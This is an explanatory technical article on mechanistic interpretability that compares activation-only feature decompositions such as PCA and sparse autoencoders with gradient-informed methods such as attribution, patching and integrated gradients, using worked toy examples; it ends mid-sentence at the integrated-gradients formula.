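# Gradient-Informed and Activation-Only Feature Decomposition of Neural Networks

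## What is a feature decomposition, and what information can it use?

A feature decomposition splits a neural network's internal activity into features, the units in which the network represents or computes something. Finding these units is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Training sets the numbers inside a network, often billions of them, but they come with no description of what they represent. Some decomposition methods use only the activity itself, while others also take into account what the rest of the network does with it.

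### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network transforms its input in successive steps called layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation. An activation is a vector, so you can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

Most work on decomposition concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one activation per token at each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write a layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

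h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the activation that enters the layer and h″ is the one that leaves it. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original transformer that function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Every module adds its output to the activation, so the activation after any layer is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all modules up to that point, a running sum called the residual stream.

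After the last layer, the network turns the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly these predictions fit real text, and is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that came next.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

The obvious candidates for features are neurons, the individual entries of an activation, and sometimes they work well. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve-detecting neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. In large language models, neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

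The case for neurons is even weaker in the residual stream, because the architecture gives its coordinate axes no special role. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix, then undoing the change in the weights that read them, would leave the network's outputs exactly the same but give it entirely different "neurons". Inside an MLP, the axes do have a special role because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though they often don't.

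Researchers usually look for directions in activation space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. This approximation has known exceptions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report work in which days, months and years lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, a shape that no single direction captures. "Feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively prefer a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally influence whether the concept shows in the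 network's behaviour.

A large advantage of directions over neurons is that a layer can hold more directions than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. Superposition is the use of such overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent on most inputs.

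Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 (present) with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that takes ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second is right unless both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.01, this readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are.

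Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained small ReLU networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

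These are toy networks, and Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise without superposition. If two features each lie along their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles to each other.

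### Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the classical way to find directions in data. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. As early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied it to a small recurrent network to follow the network's internal state through a sentence, word by word. But PCA yields at most as many components as there are dimensions, so for the code h = f₁ − f₂ it returns a single axis with both features on it.

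A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops this limit. It is a small network, separate from the one under study, that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two parts:

- The encoder computes y = ReLU(Ex + b), where E is a matrix and b a vector. The entries of y are the latents. There are many more of them than x has dimensions, and most are zero on any one input.
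- The decoder computes the reconstruction x′ = Dy + c. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space, and c is a constant offset.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a large set of activations so as to minimise a loss, which in the notation of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reads

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖y‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, weighted by λ. Ideally the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training, and the sum is used instead. An SAE could lower this penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking all its latents and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. The usual remedy is to fix every column at length one.

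Even then, the penalty distorts the result. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives the example of an SAE with one latent that has to reproduce the value 1. With λ = 1, the loss for an output y is (1 − y)² + y, which is smallest at y = 1/2. The SAE therefore reconstructs the feature at half its true strength. This effect is called shrinkage.

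The TopK variant avoids this by keeping the k largest latents for each activation, setting the others to zero, and training on the reconstruction error alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

A latent is a unit of the SAE, and it may or may not match a feature of the network. Good reconstruction does not show that it does. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with only one latent active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each point in the space, without finding any structure.

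L0, one of four quantities that recur in reports on SAEs, is the average number of latents active per input token. In a TopK SAE, L0 is k.

A latent is dead if it has stopped activating, which Gao and colleagues define as not activating for 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of their latents died without measures to prevent it, but only 7% died in their largest SAE when they used such measures.

The loss increase is the rise in the network's cross-entropy loss when the reconstruction x′ replaces x and the later layers run on x′. Some papers instead report the share of loss recovered, where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0% and perfect reconstruction scores 100%. This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are. The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%, but with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

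The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Here it compares the network's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. It reflects changes in the probabilities of all tokens, whereas cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the text.

### Gradients and Jacobians

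The gradient of a quantity with respect to an activation is a list of rates, one for each entry of the activation. Each rate is how fast the quantity changes when that entry changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The Jacobian contains these rates for several later values, with one row for each value.

Take an activation with three entries, x₁, x₂ and x₃, from which a later layer computes two values, u = 3x₁ + x₂² and v = x₁x₂. At the activation (2, 1, 5) the gradient of u is (3, 2, 0). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises u by 0.03, raising x₂ by 0.01 raises it by about 0.02, and moving x₃ does nothing. The gradient of v at the same point is (1, 2, 0). Stacked, the two rows form the Jacobian:

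| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The slopes hold only near this activation. At (2, 4, 5) the gradient of u is (3, 8, 0).

The column of zeros shows why gradients might matter to a decomposition. Suppose x₃ varies across the data far more than x₁ and x₂ do. PCA would rank it first, and an SAE would lower its reconstruction error by representing it, even though neither u nor v depends on it. If nothing else in the network uses x₃, it is a dataset feature, meaning structure that is present in the activations only because it is in the data. A model feature is structure that the network's later computation uses. The activations of one layer alone are not enough to distinguish dataset features from model features.

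### Where downstream information can enter

PCA and the standard SAE are activation-only methods because they are fitted to one layer's activations, without information about how later layers use them. Anthropic has criticized ordinary dictionary learning, the family that includes SAEs, because it "ignores gradients and weights." Training an SAE does involve gradients, but they are gradients of the SAE's own loss with respect to its own parameters. Here, a gradient-informed method depends on gradients taken through the network under study, or on how a change affects that network's later layers or output. This information can enter a method at five places.

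One is the choice of basis, the set of axes along which the method describes an activation. PCA chooses axes by variance. A method with gradients can choose them by how strongly later layers respond to changes along them, which would drop x₃ in the example above.

The training loss can also use information from the rest of the network. A standard SAE is called a local SAE because its loss depends only on the layer it reads. An end-to-end SAE puts its reconstruction back into the network and is trained to keep the network's output the same, typically by minimising the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. Anthropic proposed a milder change that keeps the usual loss and adds terms computed from the gradient.

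An SAE can also use downstream information to select which latents are active. A TopK SAE keeps the latents with the largest values, but a latent with a large value may have little effect on the output. Ranking latents by their estimated effect would select a different set from the same encoder.

A decomposition can also use the links between layers. Two dictionaries fitted separately to neighbouring layers can each be sparse even if every latent in the later one depends on hundreds in the earlier one. Fitting them together, with a penalty on the Jacobian from the earlier latents to the later ones, favours pairs of dictionaries with few connections between them. A transcoder also models the step between two activations. It is a sparse dictionary that takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it was given.

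Finally, a method can decompose the weights by trying to find components that add up to the network's trained weight matrices, such that the network needs only a few of the components on any one input.

Many studies instead fit an activation-only dictionary first and then use gradients to compute attributions, which are estimates of how much each latent contributed to some later quantity. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Marks and colleagues used attributions to pick out the latents that matter for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But the gradients here only sort latents that the earlier fit had already determined. Attribution cannot repair a dictionary that has merged two features into one latent or has no latent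 for a feature.

### What a full decomposition would have to do

Researchers can test what each of these methods recovers, and in particular whether it finds model features that activation-only methods miss. It is harder to determine whether any of them yields a full decomposition, which is a set of parts that are each used by the network and together account for all of its computation.

A full account must explain all of the activity that matters to the output. It must also correctly predict how intervening on a part changes the network's behaviour, since otherwise the part might exist only in the description. Finally, it must explain how the parts in one layer produce those in the next, which even an exact inventory of each layer's contents would leave out.

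Each of these requirements can be easy to satisfy on its own. For example, Marks and colleagues treated whatever their SAEs failed to reconstruct as an extra unit at each site, which makes the decomposition complete by construction. Anthropic pointed out that an SAE with no latents would also be complete in this sense, because the error term would contain the entire activation.

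## What do activations alone leave undetermined?

An activation-only method needs sparsity to identify a particular dictionary. Without it, infinitely many dictionaries fit the activations equally well, because for any dictionary D with codes y and any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹y gives exactly the same reconstruction. Most choices of M turn a code with a few nonzero entries into one with many, so requiring sparse codes rules them out. Under certain conditions, this requirement rules out every dictionary but one.

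### When sparse data have only one dictionary

Activations alone never determine the order of the latents or the scale of each direction. You can renumber the latents, or multiply a direction by a constant and divide its latent by the same constant, without changing any reconstruction. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) calls a decomposition essentially unique if every other decomposition that meets the same constraints differs from it only in these two ways.

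Suppose m feature directions, the columns of a matrix A, generated the data, with at most k active at a time. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) begins with k = 1. Every activation is then a multiple of a single column, so the directions of the activations are the dictionary, and one sample per feature is enough to recover it.

For larger k, their theorem needs two conditions. The first, the spark condition, is that two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same activation. This requires any 2k columns of A to be linearly independent, so the space needs at least 2k dimensions, but the number of features can be far larger. The second is that every possible set of k features occurs in the data, with enough different combinations of strengths. If both conditions hold, any dictionary of the same size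 that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes is the original one, up to order and scale, regardless of which algorithm found it.

Hillar and Sommer illustrate this by using a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images into half as many dimensions. A dictionary trained on the compressed patches looks like noise, but its codes match those of the full patches. Correlating these codes with the original pixels recovers the small edge-like filters that sparse coding finds in ordinary images. Superposition poses much the same problem because it also packs sparse features into too few dimensions.

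The theorem assumes a great deal of data. If the feature strengths are random, k + 1 samples from each possible set of k features are enough. With 100 features and three active at a time, there are 161,700 sets, so 646,800 samples are enough. With 16,000 features and 50 active, there are more than 10¹⁴⁵ sets. These sample counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer expect that others can lower them. A language model's activations might still have a unique sparse dictionary, but the theorem does not show that they do.

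*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) weakens the conditions. It allows noise, and the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to that noise. Not every set of features has to occur, as long as each feature appears in the same number r of sets and no other feature appears in all of those sets. The dictionary can also have more directions than there are true features, but then fewer of the true features are guaranteed to be in it. With 100 true features and r = 2, a dictionary of 110 directions must contain at least 90 of the true ones, but with 200 directions none are guaranteed. This matters for SAEs because researchers choose the width without knowing how many features there are. The number of samples needed per set still grows combinatorially.

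Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that language models violate such conditions because their features co-occur. Levine lists as an open problem when minimising the usual SAE loss recovers features with correlated activity, and when it merges them into one direction.

### How sparse dictionaries treat features that co-occur

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks what must be true of any dictionary if no small change to it can lower the standard SAE loss. The analysis does not assume how the data arose.

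Dorrell's main condition restricts the angle between two latents' directions based on the values one latent takes while the other is off. Once the second latent's values are shifted to have mean zero and scaled so that the lowest is −1, the range they cover while the first latent is off must include −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Independent sparse features usually satisfy this condition at any angle, because each one varies over its full range while the other is off.

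Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent. Labradors are dogs, so "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off. The range then shrinks to the single point −1, which forces cos θ = 1. The two latents would have to share one direction, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both as separate latents.

A sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary whose "dog" latent stays off for some dogs. Suppose a network represents a labrador as g + l and any other dog as g, where g and l are unit vectors at right angles. With a "dog" latent along g and a second latent along l, the penalty on a labrador is 1 + 1 = 2. If the second latent lies along g + l instead, it reconstructs a labrador by itself, so the "dog" latent stays off and the penalty falls to √2 ≈ 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct all the dogs perfectly, and the penalty on other dogs is the same.

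Dorrell cites a case of feature absorption from Chanin and colleagues, in which a latent for words starting with S failed to activate on the word "short", which had its own latent. Feature splitting is closely related. In work by Bricken and colleagues that Dorrell also discusses, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger SAE had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. The loss would produce this split even if the network had a general base64 feature, so we can't conclude from the split that the network lacks one.

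Activations alone don't determine the dictionary width at which latents should stop splitting. If two latents are active on one activation, a single latent pointing at that activation can reconstruct it with a lower penalty. Given enough latents, the best dictionary therefore has one for every ray of data, where a ray is a line of points running outward from the SAE's constant offset. Only activations very close to the offset need no latent. Gao and colleagues warned about this degenerate solution for infinitely wide SAEs, and Dorrell shows that the standard loss leads towards it.

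Even a single dimension can get either one latent or two. Dorrell shows that, under a weak penalty, a variable gets one latent if it is active less than half the time, and two with opposite directions if it is active more often. Sun and colleagues had found such opposite pairs in SAEs on Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative latents, so they resulted from the rule that latents cannot be negative and were not evidence that the model had two features.

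Dorrell also tested the condition on a real SAE, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of the about 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it on the SAE's training text. There were also no violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia, on computer code, and on activations from other layers. The violations tended to be hierarchical. For example, one latent responded to occasional French loan words in English text, but on French text it was active almost everywhere, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active.

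The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe an ideal optimum rather than any particular encoder. Still, the test suggests that the relations between an SAE's latents depend on the loss and the training text as well as on the network, so a dictionary without hierarchies is weak evidence that the network has none.

The angles between an SAE's latents also partly reflect the researcher's choice of encoder. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures interference between two latents as the product of the overlap of their directions, how often both are active, and how strong they are when both are active. If the encoder has to use the same directions as the decoder, with fixed lengths and no offset, training pushes latents that are active together towards right angles. An offset or a separate set of encoder directions lets more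 of the overlap remain. The paper's experiments with SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, are consistent with this. The paper also cites several reports that repeated training runs produce different dictionaries.

Activation-only methods are still improving. A standard encoder computes all latents in one pass, which works poorly when features overlap. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the latents over several steps, lowering a latent when an overlapping one already accounts for the same part of the activation. On Gemma-2-2B, this method needed about 6 million training tokens to match published SAEs trained on 8 billion at detecting known concepts.

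In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) decompose MLP activations into small groups of neurons that are active together. Amplifying these features steered the model's text towards a concept better than using SAE latents or directions computed from labelled examples.

### Structure that the network does not use

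Better training brings a dictionary closer to the best sparse description of the activations, but the network may not use that description. Interpretability researchers have raised four problems that would remain even with perfect optimisation. Activations can contain structure that the network does not use. The learned dictionary can divide a space differently from the network. Its entries can represent combinations whose parts the network uses separately. And when a layer computes a function, it can produce directions that no later layer uses.

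In the previous section's example, x₃ varied a lot but nothing depended on it. A network can also leave a relation between variables unused. Suppose a network computes some function of two numbers, x and y. In the data, the points (x, y) all lie on a complicated curve, but the network doesn't use this relation. The curve still shows up in the activations, because they are transformations of the inputs. An SAE with enough latents will divide the curve into segments, and each segment may look meaningful.

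Real data contain far more such relations than a finite network can learn, so a complete description of its activations could be harder to find than a complete description of what it computes. Including a neighbouring layer's activations in the analysis does not necessarily help. For example, if an MLP only rotated the plane, the curve would reappear in its output, and a transcoder could still assign latents to segments of it.

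A dictionary can also misrepresent structure that the network does use. Suppose an SAE covers a curve in a ten-dimensional space with 500 latents, each active on a short segment, while the later layers use only 100 directions. These directions represent most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does, but a few important stretches much more finely. Both dictionaries describe the same curve, yet few of their directions match. The activations alone do not show which stretches are important, because that depends on what the later layers compute. Widening the SAE would make the problem worse, since Dorrell's result on width implies that a wider SAE would cut the curve into still more pieces.

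### Colour and shape

The problem of combinations is easiest to see in a small example. A layer represents four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Its activation has four entries, one each for red, blue, square and circle. An entry is 1 if the object has that property and 0 if not.

A factored dictionary has a latent for each property, and a composed dictionary has a latent for each object. Both reconstruct every object exactly, but the factored dictionary uses two active latents per object (L0 = 2) and the composed dictionary uses one (L0 = 1). The composed dictionary also has the lower L1 penalty. The red square is (1, 0, 1, 0), a vector of length √2, so its penalty is about 1.41 in the composed dictionary and 2 in the factored one. Making the penalty stronger or weaker does not reverse this order.

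Two different networks could follow this layer. Network A has two outputs, one equal to the "red" entry and one equal to the "square" entry, so it uses colour and shape separately. Network B has a single output, 2·ReLU(red + square − 1.5), which is nonzero only for red squares.

| Object | Activation | A: colour output | A: shape output | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
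| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An activation-only method uses only the activation column, which is the same for both networks, so it must return the same dictionary for both. But the factored dictionary fits what network A does, while network B needs a latent for "red square". Any dictionary the method returns is therefore wrong about at least one of the networks. More data, a better optimiser or a different sparsity penalty would not change this.

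The activations do show that colour and shape vary independently. The difference between a red square and a blue square is (1, −1, 0, 0), and the difference between a red circle and a blue circle is the same. A method that looked for such parallels could find this factored structure, but it would find the same structure in network B, which does not use colour alone. A method built to prefer factored dictionaries would therefore get network B wrong, instead of the network that uses colour and shape separately.

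SAEs do not always favour combinations. Suppose the layer contains two groups of features, with k features from each group active at once. A factored dictionary has one latent per feature, so 2k latents are active. A composed dictionary has one latent for every pair of features, one from each group. If each latent is active whenever both of its features are, then k² latents are active. The composed dictionary is sparser for k = 1, with 1 active latent compared with 2. The dictionaries tie at 4 for k = 2, and the factored one is sparser for k = 3, with 6 compared with 9. When the factored dictionary is sparser, a well-tuned SAE would probably learn the factored features. But the later layers could still be using the pairs, because a network does not have to use the sparsest available description of its activations.

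The uniqueness theorems do not remove the difficulty, because they concern only the activations, which are the same in both networks. They do not apply to the table above, since they require strengths that vary and each object there always has the same strengths. Suppose instead that the redness and squareness of a red square could each be strong or weak, and likewise for the other objects. Seven samples of each object, all with different ratios between the two strengths, would then satisfy the conditions of Garfinkle and Hillar. The factored dictionary would be the only set of four directions that reproduces these 28 activations with at most two active latents, but network B would still respond only to the sum of "red" and "square".

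The networks do differ in their gradients. The gradient of A's colour output is (1, 0, 0, 0) on every object. The gradient of B's output is (2, 0, 2, 0) on red squares and zero on everything else.

### Directions left over from computing a function

Networks often need several neurons to compute one quantity. Say a layer has to compute x² for numbers between 0 and 3. With three neurons, ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), it can do so approximately:

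x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

This is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and linear in between. The hidden activation has three dimensions, but the output depends only on its component along (1, 2, 2), so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect the output.

Nothing in the activations singles out (1, 2, 2). If x is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the first principal component of the activations points roughly along (1, 0.77, 0.28), about 37 degrees from (1, 2, 2). An SAE trained on the same activations would learn directions that reconstruct a bent path through the space, and (1, 2, 2) need not be among them. The direction (1, 2, 2) is in the output weights. It is also the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activation on every input, so a PCA on gradients would find it.

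In a network this small, you could read the output weights. That becomes much harder when a layer computes many functions in superposition. For example, an MLP with 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, and write the results into a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each function would occupy a ten-dimensional subspace of the hidden layer, and these subspaces would have to overlap. Perhaps only one direction in each subspace would affect the later layers.

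An SAE trained on the hidden activations would fill the subspaces with directions, few of which would matter. The error would be hard to notice because all the directions in one subspace become active on inputs related to the same small task, so the top examples for each latent would share a plausible theme. It would be visible only in the connections to the next layer, where many latents would seem to interact in complicated ways to produce something simple.

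### How much the four problems prove

Defenders of activation-only methods point out that a layer's activations contain, in a fairly compact form, all the information the later layers need to make the network's prediction. Even if a dictionary divides this information differently from the network, the activations still contain the features, and a researcher could study the later layers to work out how the network combines them.

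But this defence works equally well for neurons. The raw entries of an activation contain the same information with no reconstruction error, and every feature direction is a combination of them. Researchers gave up on neurons as units because finding the right combinations was the hard part. If finding them requires knowledge of the later layers, the activation-only step has not done what a decomposition is supposed to do.

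A more practical response is to fit the dictionary first and then test it by steering, which means changing a latent's value while the network runs and watching the output. Steering can reveal a latent that the network doesn't use. It is worse at distinguishing a model feature from a nearby direction, because pushing along either has similar effects and researchers often have no standard for what the output should be. A reliable test would still help researchers compare and improve methods.

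The best argument for the activation-only approach is that people may not need the network's own units. To find out whether a model represents "red", someone can use latents for "red square" and "red circle", which together cover every red object in the example. Adding up their effects on a later layer gives the effect of redness. On this view, a readable decomposition is useful even if it divides the computation differently than the network does. Readability also depends on data. Even if you know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B, you can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

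This seems right for some purposes, such as monitoring a model for a known concept, but is less convincing for a full decomposition. With ten colours and ten shapes, a factored dictionary needs 20 latents and a composed one needs 100, and each further property multiplies the size of the composed dictionary. The composed dictionary would also split one rule about red things into ten, one for each shape. Its predictions on familiar objects could all be correct, but it would not show that the network has a single mechanism, and it would have no latent for a red shape that was absent from its training data.

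Researchers who raise the four problems do not consider them a conclusive argument against activation-only methods. Their examples are small and hypothetical, and show that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail in a language model. In many cases the sparsest description of the activations may be close to the one the network uses. The same researchers also doubt that existing methods with access to later layers can handle all four problems in their standard forms, so how to use information about those layers remains an open question.

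## What does a gradient say about a feature, and when does it mislead?

Ablation tests whether a network uses a feature by setting the feature's value to zero, running the later layers again and comparing the new output with the old one. It needs a separate run for every feature on every input. A gradient gives an approximate answer for all features at once, but it measures the effect of a very small change, and removing a feature is often a large one.

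### Activation times gradient

Let L be any number that the later layers compute from an activation x. If latent i has the value aᵢ and the direction dᵢ, ablating it moves the activation by −aᵢdᵢ. If L changed at a constant rate along the way, the ablation would lower it by

attrᵢ = aᵢ (dᵢ · ∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of L at the original activation. The attribution of a latent is thus its value times the slope of L along its direction. One backward pass through the network yields ∇L, and each latent then costs only a dot product.

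In the earlier example, u = 3x₁ + x₂² at the activation (2, 1, 5), with each entry as a feature. The gradient is (3, 2, 0), so the attributions are 6, 2 and 0. Setting x₁ to zero lowers u by 6, as estimated. Setting x₂ to zero lowers it by only 1, half the estimate, because the slope falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ decreases.

Anthropic applied the formula to an 18-layer language model that had to complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". L was the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "golf". A logit is the score a network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The latent with the highest attribution responded to words such as "layup" and "point guard". Another latent responded to the ends of names and had a high attribution for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth but not for Serena Williams. The researchers guessed that the model recognised Williams by her first name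 alone. They replaced the surnames of a handful of athletes with "Smith", and the model's answer stayed the same in exactly the cases where that latent had a low attribution.

Attribution patching uses the same estimate but compares two prompts. Activation patching replaces a component's activation a with its value a′ from a second prompt, so it measures the effect of what differs between the prompts. Attribution patching approximates that effect as (a′ − a) · ∇L. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component on a pair of prompts. Exact patching needs a forward pass per component, so patching every neuron at every token position in Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B would take 2.7 billion forward passes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

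### Gradients of the loss, the logits and the next layer

The result depends on the choice of L. Suppose feature s raises the logits of all sports and feature f raises only basketball's. The logit for "basketball" is s + f, the logit for "golf" is s, and the logit for a third token is always 0. With s = f = 1, the three probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

| Quantity L | Slope for s | Slope for f |
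|---|---|---|
| Logit of "basketball" | 1 | 1 |
| Logit of "basketball" minus logit of "golf" | 0 | 1 |
| Loss if "basketball" comes next | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| Loss if "golf" comes next | −0.09 | 0.67 |

The logit difference isolates what makes the model choose one sport over another, which is why Anthropic used it, but it hides the feature for sports in general. It also requires a researcher to pick two tokens, and many texts have no natural second candidate. The loss works on any text, but its gradient depends on the token that happened to come next, so the same feature can seem helpful on one text and harmful on another. If the model's probabilities are accurate, these gradients average to about zero over the tokens that could follow. A method that combines loss gradients over a dataset therefore needs to average their squares or absolute values.

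Both kinds of gradient can miss a feature that the next layer uses but that does not affect the current prediction, for example because the network stores it for a later token. The Jacobian from one layer to the next includes such a feature. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) chooses its directions from this Jacobian. The rest of the network may not use every next-layer value, so the method starts at the final layer and works backwards, discarding directions that have no influence.

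### How well gradients predict the effect of a perturbation

Training a local SAE penalizes all reconstruction errors of the same size equally. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) tested whether errors of the same size also affect GPT-2's loss equally. They added random perturbations of different sizes to the model's activations and recorded how much the cross-entropy loss changed. The size of a perturbation correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction.

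The gradient estimate |∇L · δ|, where δ is the perturbation, generally correlated better with the change in loss. It did best in later layers and for small perturbations. SAE reconstruction errors tend to be towards the small end of the tested range, which encouraged the researchers to build an SAE that uses gradients when it selects latents.

They also found that, from layer 3 onwards, the loss was steeper along the difference between two real activations than along random directions, even when the random directions had the same covariance as real activations. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, the difference between two activations is also a combination of feature directions. The result therefore fits the idea that the network is especially sensitive to its features. But each difference mixes many features, so the result does not show that any particular feature matters.

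These measurements support using gradients to estimate the effects of small errors more than using them in place of ablation. Removing a strong latent can move the activation much further than the perturbations for which the estimate worked best. Olmo and colleagues also mention evidence that networks are robust to small changes around real activations. Where this is true, the gradient could be close to zero even though a larger change would affect the output.

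### Saturation, confidence and redundancy

The simplest plateau occurs in a function that rises and then stays flat, such as y = min(x, 1). At x = 3, the gradient is 0, so the attribution of x is 3 × 0 = 0. Yet setting x to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. The feature is responsible for the output, but its value is so high that small changes to it have no effect.

Attention saturates in much the same way. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 and 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a paper on learned interventions, notes that a small weight α becomes large only after the score has risen by about log(1/α). For α = 0.01, this is an increase of 4.6, which would raise the weight to about 0.5. Extrapolating from the slope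 at 0.01 predicts a weight of only 0.055. The paper also notes that whether the first-order estimate is adequate is still an open problem.

Confidence has a similar effect on gradients of the loss. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that token. At p = 0.99, this is only −0.01. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the correct token's logit is 4.6 higher than the other's entirely because of one latent. The gradient predicts that ablating the latent raises the loss by 0.046, but p actually falls to 0.5 and the loss rises by 0.68, about fifteen times as much. A loss gradient can therefore make a latent look unimportant because the latent has made the model confident. The gradient of the logit difference correctly predicts that ablation reduces that difference by 4.6.

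Ablation also misleads when features are redundant. Let y = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) with x₁ = x₂ = 1, so that either feature alone is enough to keep y at 1. Both gradients are 0, and ablating either feature alone leaves y unchanged, but ablating both lowers y by 1. Testing features one at a time would lead you to discard both, even if you measured each effect exactly.

Networks can also compensate for an ablation, which is called self-repair. Anthropic describes work by Rushing and Nanda that looked at the 2% of tokens where the ablated attention head had the largest direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to the final logits. The work attributes about 30% of the self-repair on these tokens to LayerNorm, the rescaling step in a transformer. When several components push towards the same token, removing one shortens the residual stream but leaves its direction mostly the same. LayerNorm then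 scales up what is left, which partly makes up for the missing component. Measuring only direct effects is an alternative to ablation, but it misses every component that works through later ones, including everything at earlier token positions.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to attribute a prediction to the parts of an input, such as pixels. It needs a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of the features. The attribution of entry i is

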